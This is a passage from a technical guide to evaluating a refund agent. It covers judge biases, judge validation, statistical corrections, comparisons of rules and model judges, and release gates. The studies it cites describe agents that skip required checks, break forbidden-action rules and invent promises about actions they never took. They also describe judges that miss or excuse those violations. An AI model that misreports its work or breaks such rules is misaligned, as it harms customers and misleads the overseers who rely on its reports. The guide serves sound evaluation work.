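These are averages, so individual verdicts may still have flipped in both directions and cancelled out. In one pair, both agents used the same model, GLM-5.1, yet the judge scored them 0.20 apart on the end result whichever came first. The runs may have differed in quality, but that gap is more than half as large as the one between Opus and Haiku.

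*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) shows that a small average bias can hide unstable verdicts. KC damaged good answers in known ways and asked a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, to choose between each original and its damaged copy. In English, the judge favoured the first position by only seven percentage points, but it gave the same verdict in both orders for just 63% of pairs. In Swahili, the figure was 48%. Running both orders and accepting only verdicts that agree is a simple precaution, though it doubles the number of judge calls.

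KC also padded good answers with repeated sentences to test whether the judge rewards length. The judge preferred the padded copy in 3 of 40 comparisons in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. The test used only ten original answers per language and one small judge, so it is weak evidence about current large judges, but any team can repeat the method on its own judge.

The same idea works for agents. KC defines nine ways to alter a correct trace:

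- change an argument's value, remove a required argument or add a meaningless one
- replace a tool's name with another or insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist
- change a tool's result
- drop a step, cut the trace off halfway or pad it with repeated steps

KC reports no results for these altered traces, so how often judges detect them is unknown. Some alterations, such as dropping a redundant lookup, may even improve a trace. The shop should therefore choose changes that are certainly wrong, such as a refund of $45, a refund to the bank card or a missing identity check, and count how many its judge detects.

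Judges may also favour models from their own family. In AgentLens, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same 157 comparisons between agents built on those two models. They chose different winners in 23% of the comparisons. Each judge preferred the agent from its own family in 18%, and the agent from the other family in 5%. The effect was largest for pleasantness, the most subjective criterion, where each judge favoured its own family in 11 disagreements and the other family in none.

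Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, so the bias changed close calls but not the overall winner. AgentLens uses one judge, GPT-5.4, for its whole ranking, which makes scores comparable over time but doesn't remove the bias, because GPT-5.5 is in the ranking. Husain and Shankar say it is usually fine to use the same model for the agent and the judge, as long as the judge answers a narrow yes-or-no question and agrees with people. The AgentLens result fits that advice, since the bias was largest when the judge's question was least specific.

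### Checking a judge against people

A team needs to test any model judge against human verdicts. Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure, labelled by an expert the team trusts. The team puts 10% to 20% of them in the judge's prompt, uses 40% to 45% to find and fix disagreements between the judge and the expert, and keeps the rest for one final test. The final group can't be used to revise the prompt, because each revision fits the judge more closely to the examples that guided it. Ideally, the final test contains 30 to 50 examples that pass and the same number that fail.

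The percentage of runs on which a model judge agrees with an expert is a misleading measure of the judge's quality. Suppose an expert labels 100 refund runs, 90 good and 10 bad. A judge passes 81 of the good runs and fails 7 of the bad ones, so it agrees with the expert on 88. A judge that passes every run would agree on 90 but catch none of the bad ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the same warning about judges that accept most answers.

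Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the expected agreement, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The expert passes 90% of the runs and the judge 84%, so two unrelated graders with these pass rates would agree in 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 77.2% of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.772) / 0.228, or about 0.47. Kappa is zero for the judge that passes everything.

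Only 18% of LangChain's Fleet conversations contained a perceived error, so a judge that never reported one would be right about 82% of the time. The untrained Qwen model scored 83.2%, which is barely better.

Even kappa combines two kinds of mistake that have different consequences, so a team should report a rate for each. The judge in the refund example flags 7 of the 10 bad runs, a recall of 70%, and 9 of the 90 good ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Sources name these rates differently. On hamel.dev, a "positive" is a run with a failure, while statistical papers on judges often use the word for a correct run. A team that puts rates from one convention into a formula from the other will get wrong results.

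A judge's validation also goes out of date when the judge or the agent changes. If the shop moves to a new judge model that passes 95% of good runs instead of 90%, the pass rate of an unchanged agent with 90% good runs rises from 84% to 88.5%, and the agent appears to have improved. The shop should test the new judge on the same human labels and use it to regrade the baseline's saved traces before comparing results. When the agent changes a lot, the shop also needs new labels, because the old examples don't include the agent's new kinds of failure.

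### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

With both rates known, a team can estimate the true success rate from the judge's pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Let *a* be the share of good runs that the judge passes, *b* the share of bad runs that it passes, and *θ* the true share of good runs. The judge's pass rate *p* is then

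$$p = a\theta + b(1 - \theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p - b}{a - b}$$

Suppose the judge passes 90% of good runs and 30% of bad ones, and the observed pass rate is 84%. The true share of good runs is (0.84 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.90. With 900 good runs and 100 bad ones, the judge would pass 810 of the good runs and 30 of the bad ones, or 84% of the total.

With the same numbers, the judge fails 160 runs, and 90 of them are good. More than half of the failures an engineer would find in the report are therefore false alarms, even though the judge is right about 90% of good runs.

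This judge understates a true rate above 75% and overstates one below it. It also shrinks differences, so a ten-point drop in the true rate, from 90% to 80%, appears as a six-point drop, from 84% to 78%.

The corrected figure is much less certain than the raw one. Suppose the shop has 200 trials and labels for 100 good and 100 bad runs. The simpler version of Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 12 percentage points either side of 90%. Even with unlimited trials, uncertainty about the judge would still leave about nine points either side. When most runs are good, nearly all of the uncertainty about the judge comes from the estimate of *a*, so extra labels help far more on good runs than on bad ones. Lee and colleagues describe a method that divides the labelling this way after a small pilot.

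They also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide. But the same judge passes only 30% of runs in that example, which puts the corrected rate at zero, and the interval is narrower because it cannot extend below zero. A team with a good agent will probably need more labels.

The correction assumes that the judge's rates are the same for every version it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how it can fail when the rates differ. In the study, judges graded two small models' answers to exam questions, and each judge's quality was measured as *a* − *b*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Using the same rates to correct both models' biology results gave a confident but wrong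 result about which model was better.

The same reversal could happen with a refund agent. Suppose the old version succeeds in 84% of trials and the new one in 80%, but the new version writes more confident closing messages, so the judge passes 45% of its bad runs, up from 30% for the old version. If both scores are corrected using the judge's error rates on the old version, the results are 84% for the old version and 85% for the new one, so the new version wrongly appears better.

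To avoid this, the shop can label a random sample of each version's runs. It takes the human pass rate on the sample, adds the judge's pass rate on all the runs, and subtracts the judge's pass rate on the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, a method of this type held up better when judges were weak or treated the two models differently. Lee and colleagues object that such methods can be biased when the labelled runs differ from the rest, but drawing the sample at random from the same trials largely avoids this bias.

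No formula can correct the pass rate of a grader that never fails anything. In one batch of 100 coffee orders, the gate that Zhang and colleagues studied flagged nothing, although reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Because it passed every conversation, good or bad, *a* and *b* were equal and the correction would divide by zero. An observed pass rate outside the range from *b* to *a* is also a warning. With the judge above, a pass rate of 96% would imply that 110% of runs were good. A rate slightly outside the range may be due to chance, but one far outside it means that *a* and *b* no longer apply.

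### What each grader costs

The table compares graders for a pipeline like the shop's. The entries without numbers are rough orders of magnitude.

| Grader | Cost per trial | Speed | Same verdict on the same trace | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | Almost nothing | Under a second, or minutes for a long test run | Yes | A change whenever the policy, tools or data format changes |
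| Large model judge | One model call or more per criterion | Seconds to minutes | Usually | 100 to 200 labels per criterion, regular checks, and a new test for each new judge model |
| Small trained judge | Up to 82% less than a large judge, by the vendor's figures | Seconds, or up to 12 hours in LangChain's service | Usually | Retraining by the team or the vendor, and a test on the team's own conversations |
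| Person | Minutes of expert time | Hours or days | Not always | Written guidance and time to settle disagreements |

Using a separate judge for each criterion multiplies the number of calls. With five criteria, the shop's 400 trials need 2,000 judge calls for every change to the prompt. The shop can run the database checks first and skip the judges for trials that fail them, as long as it does the same for both versions and doesn't treat the judges' pass rates as rates for all trials.

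Upkeep is often most of the work of using a model judge. Husain and Shankar say a judge needs weekly maintenance and coordination between engineers, product managers and experts.

At the rate Chase and Crowder estimate for reviewing traces, labelling 200 would take two to four hours. Finding enough failures is harder. If 6% of runs contain a fault, the shop would have to read more than 800 to collect 50 bad examples. It can create more by adding faults to good traces, as KC does. These deliberate faults may be easier to spot than real ones, though, so a judge's recall is probably higher on them than on customers' conversations.

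## Rules and judges compared on the same runs

Several experiments from 2026 graded the same agent runs with both rule-based checks and model judges. The rules did better in some and the judges in others, mostly because the experiments counted different things as faults. Together, the results are a fairly good guide to which criteria a team should check with rules and which it should give to a judge.

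### Six faults at a simulated support desk

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a support desk much like the shop's. The agent has to check who the customer is, find the order, read the product's refund policy and confirm that the customer is eligible. It then refunds the authorised amount or escalates the case, and replies. The refund tool doesn't require an eligibility check, so an agent that skips it gets no error.

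A fixed script that follows this procedure produced 100 clean runs. Mohammadi then created 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault, by changing one step of a clean run and replaying the edited tool calls. Each faulty run therefore has a clean original.

Eight coded rules graded all 400 runs. For example, they require that every tool argument come from the request or an earlier result, and that an eligibility check pass before any refund. A small language model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, also graded every run in two roles: a reply-only judge, which received only the request and the final reply, and a step judge, which received the whole trace and an instruction to check each step against the procedure.

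| Fault | Does the reply change? | Eight rules | Reply-only judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order looked up again instead of the policy | No | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Policy requested for an invented product | No | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Eligibility check skipped | No | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Unauthorised amount refunded | No | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Agent stops early | Yes | 100% | 100% | 96% |
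| Invented promise in the reply | Yes | 0% | 50% | 18% |
| **All faults caught** | | **67%** | **61%** | **86%** |
| **Clean runs flagged** | | **0%** | **33%** | **0%** |

The rules missed every fault of two kinds because no rule requires the policy lookup or checks the text of the reply. The step judge did worst on invented promises. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, although there was no cancellation in any tool result. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run.

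Adding the rules to the step judge would have raised the number of faults caught only from 257 to 259. Both graders missed the other 41 faults, all of which were invented promises.

### Why each fault needs its clean original

The reply-only judge's 61% is misleading. Four kinds of fault leave the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same text for the faulty run and its clean original and could not tell them apart. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind.

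The judge often objected to correct replies. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request. Faults that occur only in refund cases therefore appeared easier to catch, since the judge would often have flagged those runs even without the fault.

*Paired discrimination* removes this effect by subtracting the judge's flag rate on the clean originals:

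$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their clean originals flagged}$$

On paired discrimination, a perfect grader scores 1, and one that can't tell the runs apart scores 0. On the 251 faults whose originals were among the 100 clean runs, the reply-only judge scored 0.16, the rules 0.60 and the step judge 0.83. An even smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It caught 99% of the faults, so a team that compared judges on recall alone would have picked it, but its paired discrimination was about zero.

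Recall can also change without any change in a judge's ability to detect faults. Mohammadi later reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the model-serving software. The judge's recall on the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged fell to between 20% and 26%, but its paired discrimination on them stayed at zero.

The step judge had more evidence and a different instruction, so Mohammadi tested these separately on the same four kinds of fault. The model scored 0.69 when given the full trace but asked only about the reply, and 1.00 when given the full trace and told to check each step. The instruction did not help without the trace.

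### What a flag is worth when faults are rare

Three quarters of the runs in this experiment contain a fault, which is far more than a working agent should produce. If *r* is a grader's recall, *f* its false-alarm rate and *π* the share of runs with a fault, the share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 50 in every 1,000 of the shop's conversations (5%) contain a fault. The reply-only judge would flag about 31 of them, along with about 314 of the 950 sound conversations. About 9% of its flags would be right, so an engineer would read about 11 flagged conversations to find one fault.

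The step judge would flag 43 of the 50 faults. It raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, and at that rate it would flag no sound conversations. But this result is also compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, at which the judge would flag 34 sound conversations and only 55% of its flags would be right. By the same method, a team would need about 740 clean runs without a false alarm to be confident that roughly 90% of flags are right.

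In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) applied the paired design to agents that work with health records. For the strongest of six judges, 63% of flags would be right if 5% of runs had a fault, and 25% would be right if 1% did.

### Artificial faults and real ones

Mohammadi also had the 14-billion-parameter model run the support desk for 60 conversations. The rules and a check on the outcome found 13 faulty runs, and the agent had stopped early in all of them. The step judge flagged only six of these, although it had caught 44 of 50 artificial early stops in the same series of tests. In the seven runs it missed, the agent's reply reads as if the case were resolved, whereas in the artificial stops the agent says it is looking into the matter.

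Thirteen failures are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and current large models are probably much better judges than the small ones in this study. Still, the step judge's 86% on artificial faults is a poor predictor of what it would catch in real use.

Results on artificial data can be just as misleading for rules. Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule that requires the script's exact sequence of calls. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order instead of the policy, and it flagged no clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that the other checks had passed. In most of these 27, the agent had escalated more than once, and in 17 it had escalated without checking eligibility. The written procedure requires that check only before money moves, so many of these runs were arguably acceptable. The lack of false alarms on the clean runs was not reassuring, because those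 runs all came from the script that the rule copies.

### A judge that had the rules and still missed violations

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared code with a judge on runs by real agents. Of its 300 tasks, 86 forbid certain actions, such as emailing an unauthorised person or closing a support ticket before the problem is solved. Code checks for these actions in the agent's tool calls and the simulated services' logs.

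The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, received the full transcript with every tool call, along with the graders' source code. In more than 2,000 runs by five models, it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the code graders had caught. When the service logs were added, it still missed all 12 and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs. Across 14 models, it missed 37 of 96 violations. The judge had the evidence and could read the rules, but it did not reliably apply them across a long record and sometimes excused the agent's violations.

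To check whether the coded rules were too strict, two people reviewed the 12 disputed cases without knowing which grader had flagged them. They agreed with the code every time. The 27 violations include only those the code found. Any harmful action that no rule covered is missing from the comparison, so the study can't show what share of all violations the rules catch.

The same judge did well on other questions. It scored 100 open-ended criteria from Claw-Eval's general tasks, such as the quality of a written answer, and gave exactly the same score as people on 96 of them.

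### Failures that the rules missed

*AgentEval*, by contrast, appears to favor model judges over rules. Its full system, with a model judge and a dependency graph, caught 89% of the steps that experts had marked as failing. A set of 47 hand-written rules caught only 58% of them, though its false-alarm rate was slightly lower, at 5%. When Guo and colleagues kept the graph but replaced the judge with rules, the system still caught only 62%.

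These results are compatible because the two studies define a fault differently. Claw-Eval defines a safety violation as a match with a written rule, which code can detect almost by definition, so it favours rule-based checks. AgentEval counts a step as failing if people rated it 1 or 2 out of 5 on questions such as whether a plan was complete or a summary was faithful to its sources. Few of those judgments can be reduced to a short rule, so this definition favours judges.

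Ghafouri's study tests both sorts of fault by planting 416 clinical errors in correct runs. A coded checker caught 71% of them, a majority vote of six judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The checker found every skipped laboratory test but no wrong medical codes, while the judges found all the wrong codes. The checker caught 70% of the values that agents had misreported from a patient's record, and the judges caught 35%. In nine of 40 reviewed cases that judges had passed, the judge had noted in its explanation that the value contradicted the record.

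All the clean runs in this comparison had already passed the checker, so they can't be used to measure how often it raises false alarms. Ghafouri also ran the checker on the agents' unmodified runs, where it flagged 9 of the 587 that the benchmark's own grader had accepted. In those nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had not looked up the laboratory result that would justify this. The checker therefore seems to reject few good runs, at least on these tasks.

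*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found a similar benefit from mixing graders. Of 560 agent actions that should have been blocked, 1.3% got past both a set of rules and one judge. With two judges, 5.2% got past both, because a second judge tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

If a run fails whenever either grader flags it, the false alarms of both graders also count. In *AgentTrust* (2026), a system that screens agents' actions before they run, adding a judge behind the rules cut missed dangers from 6.4% to 0.3% but raised false alarms from 2.1% to 4.8%. A follow-up, also called *AgentTrust* (2026), let the judge overrule the rules only when it was confident, which kept false alarms at 2.1% with misses at 0.9%.

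Code and a judge may also measure different things under the same name. *AgentLTL* (2026) used both to decide whether the evidence in 1,917 traces supported the agents' answers. They agreed on 77.6% of traces, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09. The judge accepted 6.4% of answers and the code 20.9%. Together with the agreement rate, these figures imply that only about two in five of the answers the judge accepted also passed the coded check. This contradicts the paper's suggestion that the judge treated the coded check as necessary but not sufficient.

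### Who decides what code can check

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) recommends separating criteria that a machine can check from those that need judgment, and sending each kind to a suitable grader. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, found that models are unreliable at sorting criteria this way.

Rhodes asked four models to sort 832 criteria into those that code can check, such as "logs are retained for twenty-four months", and those that need judgment, such as "the disclosure is adequate". The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with a kappa of at least 0.92. On criteria from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

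They made a more dangerous mistake on 73 criteria from a working credit agent, where they tended to classify criteria as checkable by code alone when code was not enough. Even when all four agreed that code was enough, they were right only 83% of the time, compared with 97% on the regulatory text. These errors are hard to notice because the pipeline never sends the misclassified criteria to a judge or a person.

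One of the agent's rules forbids it to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The agent fills in this field itself, so a simple lookup would only show what the agent claimed, not whether the customer consented. The shop would have the same problem if its identity check relied on a note the refund agent wrote instead of the identity service's log.

The 83% figure may be too harsh. Rhodes counts 24 criteria as needing judgment, but the original rule set marks 20 of them as needing both code and judgment, and a partial check could still be useful for those. More detailed instructions were not a good remedy. They made the models agree more often on the regulatory text, but the models were right only 58% of the time on the criteria where they newly agreed.

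Rhodes mainly covers systems that must sort thousands of outside rules while an agent is running. The shop has a few dozen criteria, so a person can sort them once. One practical way to sort a criterion is to ask whether two programmers, working separately from its written text, would write checks that agree on all the saved traces.

### Dividing the work for the refund agent

| Criterion | Grader | Evidence |
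|---|---|---|
| Amount, item and payment method | Code | The shop's database |
| Identity check before the refund | Code | The identity service's log |
| Customer agreed to the amount | Judge | The messages before the refund |
| Every promise in the reply is true | A separate judge | The reply and all tool results |
| Clear explanation of the gift-card rule | Judge | The conversation and the policy |
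| Whether an unexpected workaround is allowed | Person | The full trace and the policy |

The check on promises needs its own judge because Mohammadi's step judge focused on the procedure and accepted most false promises. Mohammadi did not test a separate judge for the reply, so the shop should test one on invented promises and on the clean originals. The shop should probably leave the agent's reasoning out of the judge's prompt, because adding it lowered paired discrimination on misreported values by 0.18 in Ghafouri's study.

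The shop could run the graders in this order:

1. Code checks that the trace is complete, then applies the rules about money and required steps. Breaking one of these rules fails the trial.
2. Judges assess the remaining criteria, one at a time.
3. Code tests any factual claim in a judge's verdict, such as that the agent made a forbidden call. When Cao and colleagues compared such verdicts with the actions each scenario required, they could confirm more than 89%.
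4. A person reviews uncertain verdicts, cases where code and a judge disagree about the same fact, and a random sample of trials that passed everything.

Running code first can improve accuracy as well as save judge calls. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), programs decided the cases they could settle with confidence and passed the rest to a model. This was more accurate than using the model alone, even when the model received fewer than half of the cases. Only the random sample in the last step protects against faults that every grader misses.

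In Claw-Eval, a single safety violation reduces the whole score to zero. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), which tests phone assistants, takes a weighted average of the rule score and the judge score in tasks that use both. With equal weights, a refund to the wrong person in a perfectly polite conversation would score 0.5. Averaging is reasonable for matters of preference, but not for payments.

### What would settle the remaining dispute

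It is still unclear whether better judges will make most hand-written rules unnecessary. Claw-Eval's judge could read the grading code but couldn't run it. A judge that can run code and query the database might catch the violations that Gemini 3 Flash missed, but none of these comparisons tested such a judge.

A fair test would use real runs from a working agent. People would mark every fault without knowing any grader's verdict, and engineers who had never seen those runs would write the rules. The test would compare the rules with a current frontier model that grades the runs twice, once with the ability to run code and once without it. Every grader would need the same evidence, and the results should include false alarms and how often the graders missed the same faults.

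If 5% of runs contain a fault, the test would need about 2,000 runs to include 100 faults. At the 50 to 100 traces an hour that Chase and Crowder estimate, one person could read all 2,000 in 20 to 40 hours. The team should repeat the comparison after several months of changes to the agent and its policies, and record the hours spent repairing rules and revalidating judges. If a judge that runs its own checks matches the rules on recall and false alarms but takes less upkeep, the shop could keep hand-written rules only for payments and identity.

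## Whether a noisy score can decide a release

When the shop tested its shortened prompt line, the old prompt failed four of 200 trials and the new one failed 12, so success fell from 98% to 94%. A standard test for comparing two percentages gives about a 4% chance of a gap this large if the prompts were equally good. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 7%. At the usual 5% threshold, a gate would block the release under the first test and approve it under the second. Both tests assume 200 independent trials per version, whereas the shop ran 40 scenarios five times each.

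### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Anthropic's guide defines two measures for repeated trials. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them do. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of independent trials of a scenario, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

An agent with a 75% success rate has a 98% chance of succeeding in at least one of three trials (pass@3) and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3). pass@k suits a tool whose user can pick the best of several attempts, such as a coding agent that proposes three fixes for a test suite to check. A refund agent gets one attempt per customer, so pass^k suits it better. A pass^3 of 42% means three customers with the same request would all get the right refund less than half the time.

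A team should calculate pass^k for each scenario and then average the results. Suppose two agents both succeed in 75% of trials overall. One succeeds 75% of the time on every scenario, so its pass^3 is 42%. The other always succeeds on three quarters of the scenarios and always fails on the rest, so its pass^3 is 75%. The first agent can fail on any scenario, while the second fails only on particular ones, so an engineer can look for the cause there.

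When there are few trials, raising the observed success rate to the power *k* overestimates pass^k on average. With *c* successes in *n* trials, an unbiased estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the trials. For four successes in five trials, this gives a pass^3 of 4/10, or 40%, while cubing the observed 80% gives 51%.

### Why a gate can't require every scenario to pass

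Fowler's rule that any failed test fails the build would block too many sound agents. With 50 scenarios at 99% reliability each, a single run passes them all about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), so the rule would block about four in ten harmless changes. To pass 95% of the time, a sound agent would need about 99.9% reliability on every scenario.

If each failure is allowed one retry, a sound agent passes 99.5% of the time. But retrying also hides real faults, as Google's rule for flaky tests would. With one retry, a scenario that the agent fails one time in five would pass 96% of the time.

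### How many trials a comparison needs

A gate can make two mistakes: it can block a version that is no worse, or approve one that is. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm (the significance level) and a 20% risk of missing a fall of a given size (80% power). If the true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent trials each version needs is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

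| Change in success rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 60% to 90% | About 30 |
| 90% to 80% | About 200 |
| 98% to 94% | About 375 |
| 90% to 85% | About 685 |
| 99% to 98% | About 2,300 |

These numbers allow for a change in either direction. A gate that tests only whether the new version is worse needs fewer trials, about 155 to detect a fall from 90% to 80% and about 540 to detect a fall from 90% to 85%.

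The first row supports Anthropic's advice that a small suite is enough early in development, when most changes have large effects. A mature agent's situation is closer to the last row. Grading errors also increase the number of trials needed. The judge described earlier makes a fall from 90% to 80% look like a fall from 84% to 78%, which would raise the requirement from about 200 trials to about 670.

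Running this many trials can be expensive. A suite of 50 scenarios with 100 trials each takes 5,000 runs. *AgentAssay* estimates that this would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for an agent that costs $5 to $15 per run.

### Why repeats of one scenario count for less

Repeating a scenario takes less work than writing a new one, but the repeats usually give the same result, as they did in Explyt's five runs of an agent built on the model GLM-5.1, reported in *AgentLens*. The table shows how often the agent passed the formal checks on each of the 32 tasks (16 scenarios in two moods).

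| Passes in five runs | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

The agent passed 72.5% of the 160 trials. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all five runs on about 20% of the tasks. It did so on 47%, because some tasks were reliably easy for it.

If *ρ* is the correlation between two trials of the same scenario, then *m* scenarios with *k* trials each provide about as much information as this many independent trials:

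$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

By a rough calculation from the table, *ρ* is about 0.37, so the 160 trials are equivalent to about 65 independent ones. With the same correlation, the shop's 200 trials per version would be equivalent to about 81.

Repeated runs of the same scenario count for less when the shop wants to predict how the agent will handle customers' requests in general. If the shop only wants to know whether the new prompt is worse on these 40 scenarios, every repeat counts fully. For predicting real use, running 200 scenarios once is better than running 40 five times, but single runs can't show which scenarios have results that vary from run to run.

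Repeats count for even less if the model provider returns saved responses to identical requests, as *AgentAssay* warns.

### Comparing versions scenario by scenario

A team can save trials by running both versions on the same scenarios and comparing the results scenario by scenario. Suppose success falls from 90% to 80%, with one trial per scenario. If the versions' results are unrelated, 18% of all scenarios will pass on the old version and fail on the new one, and 8% will do the reverse. If the versions mostly succeed and fail on the same scenarios, those figures might be 12% and 2%. The fall is still ten points, but the measured fall varies less by chance, so the team needs just over 100 scenarios to detect it instead of about 200.

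Guo and colleagues use this kind of pairing for one of AgentEval's two regression-alert thresholds. A paired bootstrap repeatedly draws scenarios at random, with replacement, and recalculates the difference in score between the versions each time. A fall is significant at the 5% level if a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. The other threshold is a departure of more than two standard deviations from the agent's score history. The history helps because it includes day-to-day variation, which a single paired comparison can't measure.

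In a test with six simulated updates to each of three workflows, 88% of the regressions the system reported were real, and it found 94% of the real regressions. With only 18 cases, one different verdict would move these figures by several points. Most alerts in the later pilot were borderline or false, which suggests that many alerts should prompt an investigation before they block a release.

Pairing does not resolve the shop's case. The whole drop comes from three scenarios about partial returns. About 4% of bootstrap samples would leave out all three by chance, so the result is again close to the threshold.

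Testing each scenario separately doesn't work either. With 40 tests at the 5% level, a couple of false alarms would be normal. *AgentAssay* uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the strongest of 40 results to have a p-value below 0.125%. A scenario that went from five passes in five trials to none in five would have a p-value of about 0.4%, so the gate would not flag even a complete collapse. Six trials per version would be just enough to detect a collapse, but detecting a partial decline would take many more.

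The shop would do better to use the first run to find suspicious scenarios and then test those with new trials. It could run the three partial-return scenarios ten more times with each prompt, or 60 conversations in all. If the old prompt succeeded in all 30 of its trials and the new one in 15, the chance of such a gap between equally good prompts would be far below one in 10,000. The trials have to be new because the shop chose these scenarios for their bad results, which may have been partly bad luck.

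### Stopping once the evidence is clear

A fixed number of trials is wasteful if the new version is obviously broken after ten. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence after every trial and stops as soon as it is strong enough. Suppose the shop wants to know whether an agent succeeds 90% of the time or only 80%, with 5% false alarms and 20% misses. The test keeps a running total:

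- Each failure is twice as likely at 80% success as at 90%, so it adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693.
- Each pass is slightly less likely at 80%, so it adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118.
- The test reports a regression if the total reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.773.
- It clears the version if the total falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.558.

Four failures in a row bring the total to 2.773 and signal a regression. Fourteen passes in a row clear the version. In mixed results, each failure cancels about six passes. The test takes about 37 trials on average if the true pass rate is 90% and about 43 if it is 80%. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 69.

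These numbers are much lower than 200 per version, mainly because the test compares one version with a fixed standard and doesn't have to measure a baseline as well. This also limits what the test can find. The shop's new prompt succeeds in 94% of trials, so the test would probably clear it, even though the prompt handles partial returns badly. The order of the scenarios matters too, because if the first 14 are all simple refunds, the test may stop before it reaches a hard one.

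A team can't safely stop early by repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test. If it applies a 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, it will raise a false alarm about 14% of the time when there is no real difference. Wald's thresholds account for checking after every result.

*AgentAssay* measured how much the sequential method saves. The experiment covered shopping, customer support and code generation with four models, and repeated each method 25 times on ten combinations of model and task. The sequential test used 22 trials instead of the fixed test's 100, which cut the average cost of a check by about 78%, from $0.287 to $0.064.

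But nobody had introduced a regression, and every agent passed every trial, so the sequential test always stopped at 22 trials. The 78% saving is for agents that pass every trial, and agents that sometimes fail would need more. One worked example in *AgentAssay* gives an average of 34 trials to detect a fall in pass rate from 90% to 80%, with 5% false alarms and 10% misses, but the paper's own formula gives about 53.

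The same experiment compared pass/fail results with behavioural "fingerprints", sets of 14 numbers that describe a run's tool use, length, errors and cost. The reported power to detect changes was 86% for fingerprints and zero for pass/fail results. Zero was correct for the pass/fail tests because success had not fallen. Without a known regression, the experiment can't show how many of the fingerprint detections were useful and how many were false alarms. A fingerprint might still be a good reason to read some traces, but this experiment is not enough evidence to let it block a release.

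### Scenarios that turn from pass to fail

An average score can stay the same even when a new version fixes ten scenarios and breaks ten others. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) bases its release gate on these individual changes. The system runs an agent on a set of tasks, has a model describe the failures, and writes scripts that look for patterns in them. It then produces one candidate version with changes to the prompt, code or tools. The gate counts how many previously failing tasks now pass and how many previously passing tasks now fail. It also checks whether the fixes match the problem the candidate was meant to solve.

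The table shows five of the 11 candidates for StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool use.

| Candidate | Tasks fixed | Tasks broken | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | Accept |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | Reject |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | Reject |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | Accept |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | Reject |

Candidate 3 shows how this gate differs from an ordinary one. It fixed more tasks than any other candidate and would have raised the total by 14, but it broke 4% of the tasks that had worked, which would hurt users who rely on them.

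Zhang also ran the system without the gate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. The final score on separate test tasks was slightly higher without the gate, at 35.0% instead of 34.2%. However, the releases broke 95 working tasks in total instead of 18, and the share of working tasks that broke was 14.8% instead of 3.1%. Four releases were "bad" without the gate and none with it. That difference is partly to be expected, because a bad release is one that breaks too many tasks, and the gate rejects candidates largely for that reason.

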